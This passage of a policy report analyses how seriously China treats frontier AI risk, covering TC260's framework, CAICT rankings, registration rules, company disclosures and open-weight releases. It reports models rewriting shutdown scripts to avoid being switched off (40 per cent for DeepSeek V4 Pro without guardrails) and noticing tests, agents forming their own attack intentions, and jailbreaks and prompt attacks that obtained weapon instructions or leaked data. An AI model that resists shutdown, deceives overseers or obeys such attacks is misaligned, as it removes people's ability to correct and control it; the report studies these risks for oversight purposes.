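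The same concern appears in the section on cyberattacks, most of which is conventional. The section predicts that AI will give unskilled attackers new abilities and outpace defences built on fixed rules. It also describes a case with no human attacker, in which an agent with a legitimate task forms its own intention to attack and carries it out, in the worst case causing a large incident without warning.

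The drafters' boldest passage is in the preface, where they write that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), in which AI systems improve AI systems. They add that whether the speed and direction of that progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕). The wording is cautious and commits no one to action. But this is the scenario that worries many Western researchers most, and the drafters put it on the first page.

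These passages count against the claim that Chinese and Western ideas of "AI safety" share only a name. None of them concerns socialist values, and a Western safety researcher could have written the box on shutdown. The motives may still differ, since Sheehan and Singer say the party fears that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's". But it may not matter whose control officials have in mind for a narrow purpose such as agreeing on tests for shutdown resistance.

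#### Countermeasures

The proposed defences are less developed than the descriptions of danger. Version 2.0 asks developers to keep sensitive material on weapons out of training data. It calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. It also lists more than 30 measures for particular stages of an AI system's life, such as rolling back to an earlier version, watermarking output and checking outside tools.

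A year later, version 3.0 reports cases of models disabling their shutdown scripts. These cast doubt on the one-click control, since a switch protects people only if the system cannot tamper with it. For catastrophic risks in general, the drafters propose to "actively research" norms that countries could agree on, which amounts to admitting that they don't yet have an answer. They repeat Xi's formula of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and call for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products and make mistakes under supervision. An appendix sets out how to manage the risks of agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a separate 90-page TC260 report that identifies 11 threats from agents. Most are everyday failures such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, though some remedies, such as limits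 on an agent's autonomy, suggest a worry about control.

#### Who is meant to read it

As with leaders' speeches, the intended audience matters. TC260 publishes an English translation of each version, and the first two cite Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as their purpose. Version 3.0 appeared shortly before a meeting between Xi and Trump, and its drafters promote China's new World AI Cooperation Organization. Sheehan and Singer still judged in 2025 that the main audience was domestic. The CAC had released version 2.0 at Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had led to Chinese standards. Version 3.0 was also released at Cybersecurity Week, at its opening in the provincial capital of Jinan.

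At home, however, state media did little to publicise the most alarming parts. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an explainer on the website of China's national radio, quotes an official from the CAC's data and technology centre on four gaps that need attention: polluted training data, back doors in open-source components, poor testing of safeguards, and problems that cut across data security and personal information. Another expert describes a system of company self-assessments, outside checks and spot checks by regulators. Neither mentions deception, shutdown, weapons or self-improvement. Version 3.0 may reflect what the specialists fear, but the explainer is probably closer to what the regulator expects companies to work on this year.

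### Where catastrophic risk ranks

The framework lists risks but doesn't show which take priority. The think tank CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025 that does rank them. According to Concordia AI's summary, the report orders risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is.

| Priority | Kind of risk | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
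| High | Risks that current systems already show | Grave consequences, high likelihood |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Lower severity, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control linked to AGI | Very high severity, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage; threats of limited scope | Little harm so far |

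CAICT thus ranked data leaks from chatbots above the loss of human control. It still considered loss of control the greater danger, and asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But its method lowers the ranking of any catastrophe that has not begun. A technology that doesn't exist yet scores low on both likelihood and maturity, though the maturity score largely repeats the likelihood score. If CAICT had ranked risks only by severity multiplied by likelihood, loss of control could have been near the top, depending on how unlikely CAICT thinks it is.

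The report also omitted biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those dangers. CAICT was far more active on cyberattacks, where harm is easy to demonstrate, and ran its own tests on 15 coding models. CAICT acknowledged that foreign evaluations tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones tend to concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

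This ordering is consistent with CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that people in the Chinese AI industry were occupied with American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright.

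CAICT's ranking may already be out of date. In February 2026, CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark with a frontier safety section covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* called it the most comprehensive overhaul of the tests so far. CAICT may have moved these risks up its list, or it may just have begun the preparation its report recommended.

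On 10 September 2026, four days before TC260 released version 3.0, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had warned about loss of control and biological risks. This warning carries more weight than CAICT's benchmark because the CAC can block a chatbot's public release and CAICT cannot. The CAC also issued the rules that Colville cites as proof that Beijing means something else by safety. However, the warning does not require developers to test for either danger.

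By a rough count of headings and pages, catastrophic risk makes up somewhere between a twentieth and a sixth of what these documents cover. In version 2.0, weapons misuse and loss of control were two of nearly thirty risks. In version 3.0, one of the 17 inherent risks is about models that deceive or resist people, and derivative risks, which include escape from human control, take up about three of the 19 pages on risk in the English text. Frontier safety is one of six parts of CAICT's new benchmark. These counts don't measure staff or money. They also depend on what counts as catastrophic, and would be higher if they included cyberattacks that agents launch by themselves.

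The share is larger in statements of principle than in the standards that developers have to meet. Preventing loss of control, for example, is one of the framework's five principles. The share has grown since 2024, mostly in non-binding documents. Even version 3.0 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务).

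## What must Chinese developers do, and what do they do in practice?

China's binding AI rules mostly govern the content that models generate for the public. Tests for weapons misuse or loss of control remain largely voluntary, though several leading developers began publishing some in autumn 2026.

### One chatbot's route to the public

The generative AI measures of 2023 require a security assessment and registration with the CAC for any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers almost every public chatbot. TC260 set out how to do the assessment in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which later became a national standard.

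Company staff first read a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96 per cent must be free of illegal or harmful content. They then write at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 risks that Colville examined. They test the model on 1,000 of these, drawn at random, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse 95 per cent of a second set of at least 500 questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a third set of at least 500 questions on sensitive but permitted subjects, such as China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

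The company then sends its report to the provincial office of the CAC, where officials try the model themselves before the national office decides.

The 2024 document also tells providers, in one sentence, to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that help users write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It attaches no questions, scores or thresholds to this advice.

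Since April 2026, measures issued by the industry ministry and nine other bodies have also required companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees, which review AI projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. Concordia AI notes that the draft required committees only "where conditions permit", and that the final text dropped this exception. A committee could consider whether a planned model might escape control, but supporting standards that CAICT and another state institute had not yet written will determine whether it has to.

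| Step | What the company has to do | Test for catastrophic misuse? | Test for loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Get a committee's approval for the project | Only if the committee asks | Only if the committee asks |
| Data check | Sample the training data for illegal content | No | No |
| Question tests | Reach the required scores across 31 risks | Advice only | Advice only |
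| CAC registration | Submit the report and let officials try the model | None required | None required |
| Labelling | Mark generated text, images, sound and video | No | No |
| Incident planning | Prepare to contain and report failures | Brief mention of cyberattacks | No |

The rules also leave out models that never become a public service. In 2025 a group of Chinese experts, including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained in the journal *Science* that the rules focus on service providers and exempt research and open-sourcing models. *AI Safety in China* reports that the experts thought this was good for innovation but wanted "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. A developer can therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without the CAC ever reviewing it. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who contributed to the *Science* article, has said that the rules for frontier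 AI do not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), she said they rely mainly on researchers' ethics and on "timely reporting to the government".

### Labels, incidents, companions and agents

Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) describes tighter enforcement this year, partly because of these rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Both belong to ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, so the CAC is willing to enforce its rules against powerful firms.

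The legislature added Article 20, on AI, to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Under it, the state will support AI research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is in the chapter on what the government promotes, and *AI Safety in China* concludes that it gives developers no new duties. Although Article 20 is law, it requires less of companies than TC260's question tests do.

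The emergency-response guidelines of September 2025 are more practical. TC260 tells companies to form response teams, hold drills, monitor models in real time and report significant incidents to regulators. If something goes wrong, they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model. The guidelines sort incidents into four levels. The top level includes, for example, large-scale misinformation that threatens national security, and the second includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. The guidelines don't mention loss of control or biological weapons, but a company that followed them would still have a response team, real-time monitoring and a way to report to regulators if a model escaped.

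In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies finalized a regulation on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. It bans virtual partners and family members for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. As with the generative AI rules, the final version was easier on companies than the draft. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, while the final text requires "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact. Some major platforms suspended their role-playing characters anyway while they reviewed the requirements, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

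The authorities have handled AI agents mostly through warnings and standards. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer, spread quickly through China in early 2026. The industry ministry warned about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March the national computer emergency centre warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data, and the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using it safely. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, running and removing it, and proposed eight standards for agents, six of them to be written within two years. Concordia AI expects the episode to speed up this work.

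The risk of being sued gives developers another reason to be careful. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers owe more care when their systems are more autonomous. A developer that skipped well-known tests on an autonomous agent might therefore find it harder to argue that it had been careful, but the court can act only after someone is harmed.

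### The AI law that does not exist yet

A comprehensive AI law could close the regulatory gap that exists before a product's public release. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, and legal scholars responded with drafts. A 2024 draft, translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would make developers assess and explain their products' risks and set up human supervision. The legislature's later plans were vaguer. Zhang, who led the drafting, argued that lawmakers had changed their approach but had not given up on a law. Concordia AI reports that she also thinks AI requires changes to existing laws, such as the one on road traffic.

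Since then the scholars have paid more attention to extreme risks. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who leads another drafting group, wants the State Council to have a legal "safety valve", a power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems under strict conditions. In early 2026 his group proposed that developers of foundation models monitor and prevent catastrophic crises caused by technical loss of control. A third group, at Nanjing University, published a 13-page "basic law" in April that leaves most details to later regulations.

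Zhou admits that China's lawyers don't agree on whether the country needs such a law now. That April, two articles in state media argued that it doesn't, because a single statute would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. In the view of Geopolitechs, academic debate has had limited influence on policy, and the CAC prefers to work through TC260.

The government's position shifted in November 2026, when Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, said that planned legislation would cover data, computing power and algorithms as well as important uses of AI. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that officials also intend to write safety standards that start at the development stage, but finds no timetable or finished rules. If the standards do cover development, they will apply to models that never enter the registration system. It is too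 early to know whether they will include tests for loss of control or just more checks on data.

### What companies have promised

In December 2024 the 17 signatories of the AI safety pledge promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and study frontier risks. The AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, organised the pledge. At the Seoul summit that May, Zhipu (also called Z.AI) had already joined Western companies in promising to define intolerable levels of risk. The Chinese pledge is looser because it sets no point at which a company should stop. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a further set of commitments on agents.

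The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, does try to define when a developer should stop. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider risks to society. For each serious danger, it tries to set a "red line" that a model must not cross and a "yellow line" that gives early warning. A developer tests a model against these lines before deciding whether to release it, add safeguards or hold it back. The laboratory applies the method in its own research, testing for risks such as self-replication, deception and AI that does AI research unsupervised. But the laboratory and Concordia AI can't compel Alibaba or DeepSeek to use the framework.

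There is less evidence about what happens inside the companies. In 2025 Alibaba published a report on its alignment methods, red-teaming and content filters. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had set up a safety department that year. The department is weak evidence by itself, because ByteDance also needs staff to meet the CAC's content requirements. It would be stronger evidence if the department could delay a launch over a dangerous capability.

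EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Most of the research groups are at universities, so the figures mostly measure academic interest and are weak evidence of what a company does with a finished model.

### What companies publish

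The research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those had results available by launch day. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises the count, adds that companies may have run tests privately. The percentage also counts small and old models the same as flagships, so it probably understates how often companies report on their most important models. Even so, nine models with results at launch is very few for a period of almost six years.

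The record improved soon afterwards. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists steps by five companies:

- Tencent published an 81-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its Hy4 model. It was the first major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks.
- DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to test whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.
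- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and then released its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

Some of these steps have drawbacks for the companies. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful to attackers. This may also make a model worse at legitimate security work. The timing of the disclosures is less impressive, since users had no published results when they first tried Hy4 or DeepSeek's model. When Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November, it said the system cards would follow "in the coming days". The report on DeepSeek's model came out more than three months after 13 August, the date in the model's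 name.

American developers publish more, partly because they have to. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) applies the same 37 indicators to developers from several countries. Its reviewers credit Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. They also criticise these frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and independent audits, and Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause.

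The index is biased against companies that disclose little. Its grades depend largely on public documents, with gaps filled by a survey that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer. Neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Reviewers gave the whole industry its lowest marks for existential safety, the category that covers loss of control.

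### What tests of the models have found

Learning how a company's models behave requires testing them, because its disclosures only show how open it is. The fairest way to compare Chinese and American models is to run the same test on both.

Concordia AI has done this since late 2025 on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its risk index combines how capable a model is in a dangerous area with how reliably it refuses or avoids harmful behaviour. In the first report, the highest index so far had risen within a year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. The index stayed low in all four areas for the GPT and Claude families, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, it spiked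 early in some areas and then declined. American developers did better on this measure, and some Chinese ones were catching up.

The report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. In July, Concordia AI announced a much larger change, with risk indices up severalfold and several models past a key threshold.

A rise like that can happen without developers becoming careless. A simplified index might multiply a model's dangerous capability by the share of harmful requests it accepts. If capability rises from 20 to 60 while that share falls from 50 to 30 per cent, the index rises from 10 to 18, even though the safeguards have improved. The July figures also came with a new version of the platform, so changes to the tests may explain part of the increase.

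In July 2025 CAICT, a state-affiliated tester, examined 15 open-source coding models, all Chinese: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", the best grade. Testers posing as people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. Against more advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. When asked to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, they resisted in 53.7 per cent of cases.

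CAICT deserves credit for publishing these poor results, but it did not name the dangerous models, which spares the companies embarrassment and leaves customers unable to avoid those models. Companies also choose whether to enter the yearly tests, for which they receive certificates. Concordia AI found that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the risks in CAICT's new benchmark.

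In late 2025, Colville of the China Media Project asked DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max for dangerous instructions, using a role-play trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier to disguise the requests. In English, he obtained instructions for fentanyl, anthrax and several explosives. OpenAI had long since blocked the trick and closed his accounts after a single attempt. He also cites DeepSeek's own technical papers, which report that such attacks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI.

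Colville's test shows that a basic protection was missing, but he doesn't report how many attempts he made or how often they failed. He also doesn't mention a specialist checking whether the instructions would work. DeepSeek's figure complicates his point about China because Alibaba did better under the same regulator, so differences between companies matter as well as differences between countries.

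#### The DeepSeek assessment of November 2026

The most detailed test of a current Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned it for a fee fixed in advance and had no right to revise or veto the findings. The testers used the model over the internet, as a customer would, without seeing its inner workings. They tested it with and without extra guardrails and compared it with its April predecessor, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

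DeepSeek's model was less capable of dangerous tasks than the best closed and open models in all five areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't complete an attack on a live target on its own. It beat the human baseline on some biology tests and could make laboratory troubleshooting easier for someone with bad intentions. It was much safer than its predecessor but still clearly more willing than the other models to argue for harmful positions.

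The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework describes this behaviour, which has now been measured in a leading Chinese product. The testers warn that the model often identified the shutdown test as a test. This may have made it behave better, or it may have led it to treat the scenario as unreal and rewrite the scripts more often, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

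Attackers who adapted their prompts to the DeepSeek model's defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, with the biggest gain in biology. The guardrails protect users of DeepSeek's service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

Much of this evidence comes from one organisation, Concordia AI, which runs the monitoring platform, co-wrote the risk framework, and publishes the annual *State of AI Safety in China*, whose 2026 edition appeared in July. It also advises companies and belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with developers and officials. It still appears to publish bad news, such as rising risk indices and DeepSeek's shutdown results, but few outsiders have checked its measurements.

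### Do strict content rules help with frontier risks?

Some observers see China's content rules as practice for regulating more serious dangers. The CAC already has a registration process, requires certain test scores and can keep a product off the market. It could add tests for weapons knowledge or shutdown resistance. Companies have also shown that they will change their products to comply, as when platforms switched off role-playing characters because of the companion rules.

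Colville draws the opposite lesson. He asks why Chinese models are worse than American ones at something as basic as refusing to explain how to make anthrax, when China is much keener to regulate AI. He answers that Chinese officials care most about political control and national standing, and put these ahead of safety when they conflict with it.

The record partly supports both views. The content rules show that the state can stop a launch and make companies spend money on compliance. But the skills used to review content don't transfer easily to testing for dangerous behavior. A reviewer can grade answers about politics with a list of forbidden subjects, but to find out whether an agent will copy itself or disable a shutdown script, testers need to build a realistic computer environment, watch what the agent does over many steps, and check whether it has noticed the test. A high refusal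 rate on plain questions also doesn't mean a model will refuse disguised ones, which may be why an old trick still worked on models that had passed the CAC's review.

China does have people with these skills. In March 2026 TC260 made Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chair of its new working group on AI safety, and at the group's first meeting he asked for work on frontier risks. The group's six priorities for 2026 include agents, guardrails, data protection and AI companions, but none is a requirement to test for catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

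Colville's explanation therefore accounts better for what the CAC has required so far. Officials have had a working checkpoint since 2023 and have used it mainly to check content. CAICT and the payments company Ant Group also at first treated DeepSeek-R1, a new kind of model that reasons at length before it answers, as a content problem. After testing it, they reported that 6 per cent of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories and called this a "new type of content security risk".

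The weakness in his account is that he treats political control and frontier safety as competing goals. Thorbecke points out that a party obsessed with control has little reason to let autonomous machines act outside it. That motive might eventually lead to strict tests, but by early December 2026 it had not led to a binding one. Officials could add one to the planned legislation. A rule that could delay a flagship Chinese model because it resisted shutdown would be credible evidence that China takes safety seriously, since the government would be accepting a possible setback to its own industry.

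## Does releasing open-weight models count against Chinese concern for safety?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu let anyone download their best models. The government could stop these releases but has mostly encouraged them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised in July that Beijing still allowed Moonshot to release the weights of a model as capable as Kimi K3. His surprise is reasonable if Chinese officials fear AI as much as their speeches suggest.

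### What a release gives up and what China gains

A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Users can also remove the safeguards, as version 3.0 of TC260's framework acknowledges.

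China gains a lot from releasing open models. According to Cheung and Wang, downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. Developers have built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme built one of its own models on it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) says that adoption on this scale might change which countries rely on whose technology. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, welcomes that prospect and argues that countries which adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them.

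Open weights also have benefits within China. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to the models, and banks, ministries and the army can run them offline on confidential data. Openness helps the companies that release models overcome distrust. Li Zixuan of Zhipu has said that a Chinese company can't get into the American market without releasing its weights, because customers there won't accept a service that runs on the company's own servers.

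A state that feared misuse more than it valued the benefits of open models would restrict releases. Allowing a release therefore suggests that officials think the gain exceeds the harm it would add beyond what attackers can already do with existing models, not that they see no danger. For a model that trails the best ones, the added harm could be small.

Even this inference assumes that officials had considered the matter. China's generative AI rules exempt open-sourcing, so the early releases may reflect a gap in the rules rather than a judgement about risk. That explanation no longer applied by the summer of 2026, when the commerce ministry was discussing limits on advanced models with the companies that make them.

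### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, calls it the largest open-weight model to date.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, well short of the leading American models, but finished the attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate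 route for the attacker, so real networks would usually be harder to attack.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or from attempting offensive operations in testing. Moonshot therefore gave up little working protection against hacking when it published the weights. It mainly lost the chance to add better protection later to copies it no longer controls. The tests don't show that K3's safeguards were worse than American ones, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities.

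The institutes first published their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights, so officials in Beijing could have seen a warning in time to intervene. Officials had also been discussing such limits with other developers for weeks. Their inaction therefore looks deliberate. The day after the launch, Xi had told his audience at the World AI Conference to encourage open source.

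Moonshot's motive was at least partly commercial. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports, from conversations with Moonshot staff, that researchers favoured open release because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. The company seems to have compromised. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the weights came with a custom licence, and Webster writes that Moonshot seeks a share of the revenue from businesses that host its models.

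### Two companies hold something back

Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights. It said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and it wanted to strengthen the safeguards before releasing them. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company missed its announced date and published the weights on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Zhipu had added two weeks of safety evaluation. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights.

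Zhipu had reason to be cautious. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack, up from 24.4 for the previous version. On another test, of how well models find flaws, it narrowly beat two of the best American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it remained behind both at exploiting flaws.

Zhipu's safeguards for GLM-5.3 suit a hosted service better than a downloadable model. Zhipu said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training are included in the weights, and users can undo them with more training. The licence requires a safety review only when an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer the model to others as a service. That clause affects big cloud companies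 that might compete with Zhipu for customers, but not hackers.

The warning about hacking ability was also good publicity. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on launch day Zhipu opened a website listing more than 2,400 security flaws that its models had found, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Still, the delay is some evidence of concern inside the company, since Zhipu missed a public deadline and gave a safety reason when it did not have to. The delay is much weaker evidence that the state is concerned, because a model that led on finding flaws became free to download after two weeks, and the only check Zhipu described was its own.

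Moonshot went further in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material on hacking from the training data and from the tasks on which the model practised, while keeping general programming skills. This kind of safeguard holds up better after release than a filter does, because a user who wants the missing skill has to train it back in. It also reduced the model's ability somewhat. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the curbs.

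K3.1 Pro still scored higher than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed but did not reverse the growth of its models' hacking ability. The company says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed American models, this limit rises whenever those models improve, and a company that trails them will seldom reach it.

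Moonshot announced the curbs eight days after the commerce ministry proposed controls on AI hacking tools, but it must have chosen its training data before the proposal came out, so it was probably not just complying. It may have anticipated the controls from reports of the ministry's talks, or it may have acted out of concern about safety. It is hard to tell which from outside the company.

Keeping a model closed is not necessarily a sign of caution either. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. Webster thinks Alibaba most likely did this to win customers for its cloud computing business. Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

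### From closed-door talks to export controls

Chinese scholars had been discussing limits on open weights before the ministry acted. At a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive technology would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the release of any weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

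The commerce ministry's talks began in June. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu were among the companies involved and that the state planning agency also took part. Washington had just blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking abilities, a restriction it later lifted. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, interprets the Chinese talks as a similar response to cyber risk, in tension with China's open-source strategy.

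However, some of the ideas under discussion had little to do with misuse. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials considered restricting the funding of AI start-ups and making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak Chinese model technology. These measures would protect Chinese technology from foreigners. A ministry worried mainly about hackers would have had more reason to assess what a model can do before its weights are released.

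The companies had obvious reasons to object to limits on release. One is Li's point about American customers, and another is that a start-up short of chips gains when others pay to run its model. In public, Moonshot has argued that openness helps security because more organisations can use open models to inspect and repair their own software, including neglected old systems.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes how the draft would treat different exports, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) gives the ministry's reasons.

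| What goes abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Use of a model through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |
| Open-source AI technology | Could qualify for an automatic licence |
| A model on a Chinese company's own cloud overseas | Could qualify for simpler licensing |
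| A model installed locally overseas | Can need a licence if it contains restricted technology |
| AI tools that help find software flaws | Restricted |
| AI that generates and alters malicious code | Banned |

The last two rows are the best evidence of a safety motive. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malware without human help and could threaten critical infrastructure. The same draft would ban the export of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, so officials use the list to contain hazards.

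A wish to protect technology explains most of the draft better than worry about misuse does. If misuse were the main worry, open release would face the strictest treatment, since it gives unvetted people access to a model. Instead it could get an automatic licence, while a company that installs a closed model for a known foreign customer might have to apply for permission. This makes sense if the aim is to keep secrets, because only a closed model has secrets that can leak from a foreign server. The rest of the list also suggests this aim, since it covers solar panel manufacturing and bans selling ownership of certain drug technologies.

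Commercial interests also played a part, because the exemption for websites and apps lets Chinese companies keep their foreign customers. On 20 October, after the US government told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, China's commerce ministry protested and said Chinese companies provide safe and reliable services to the world, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

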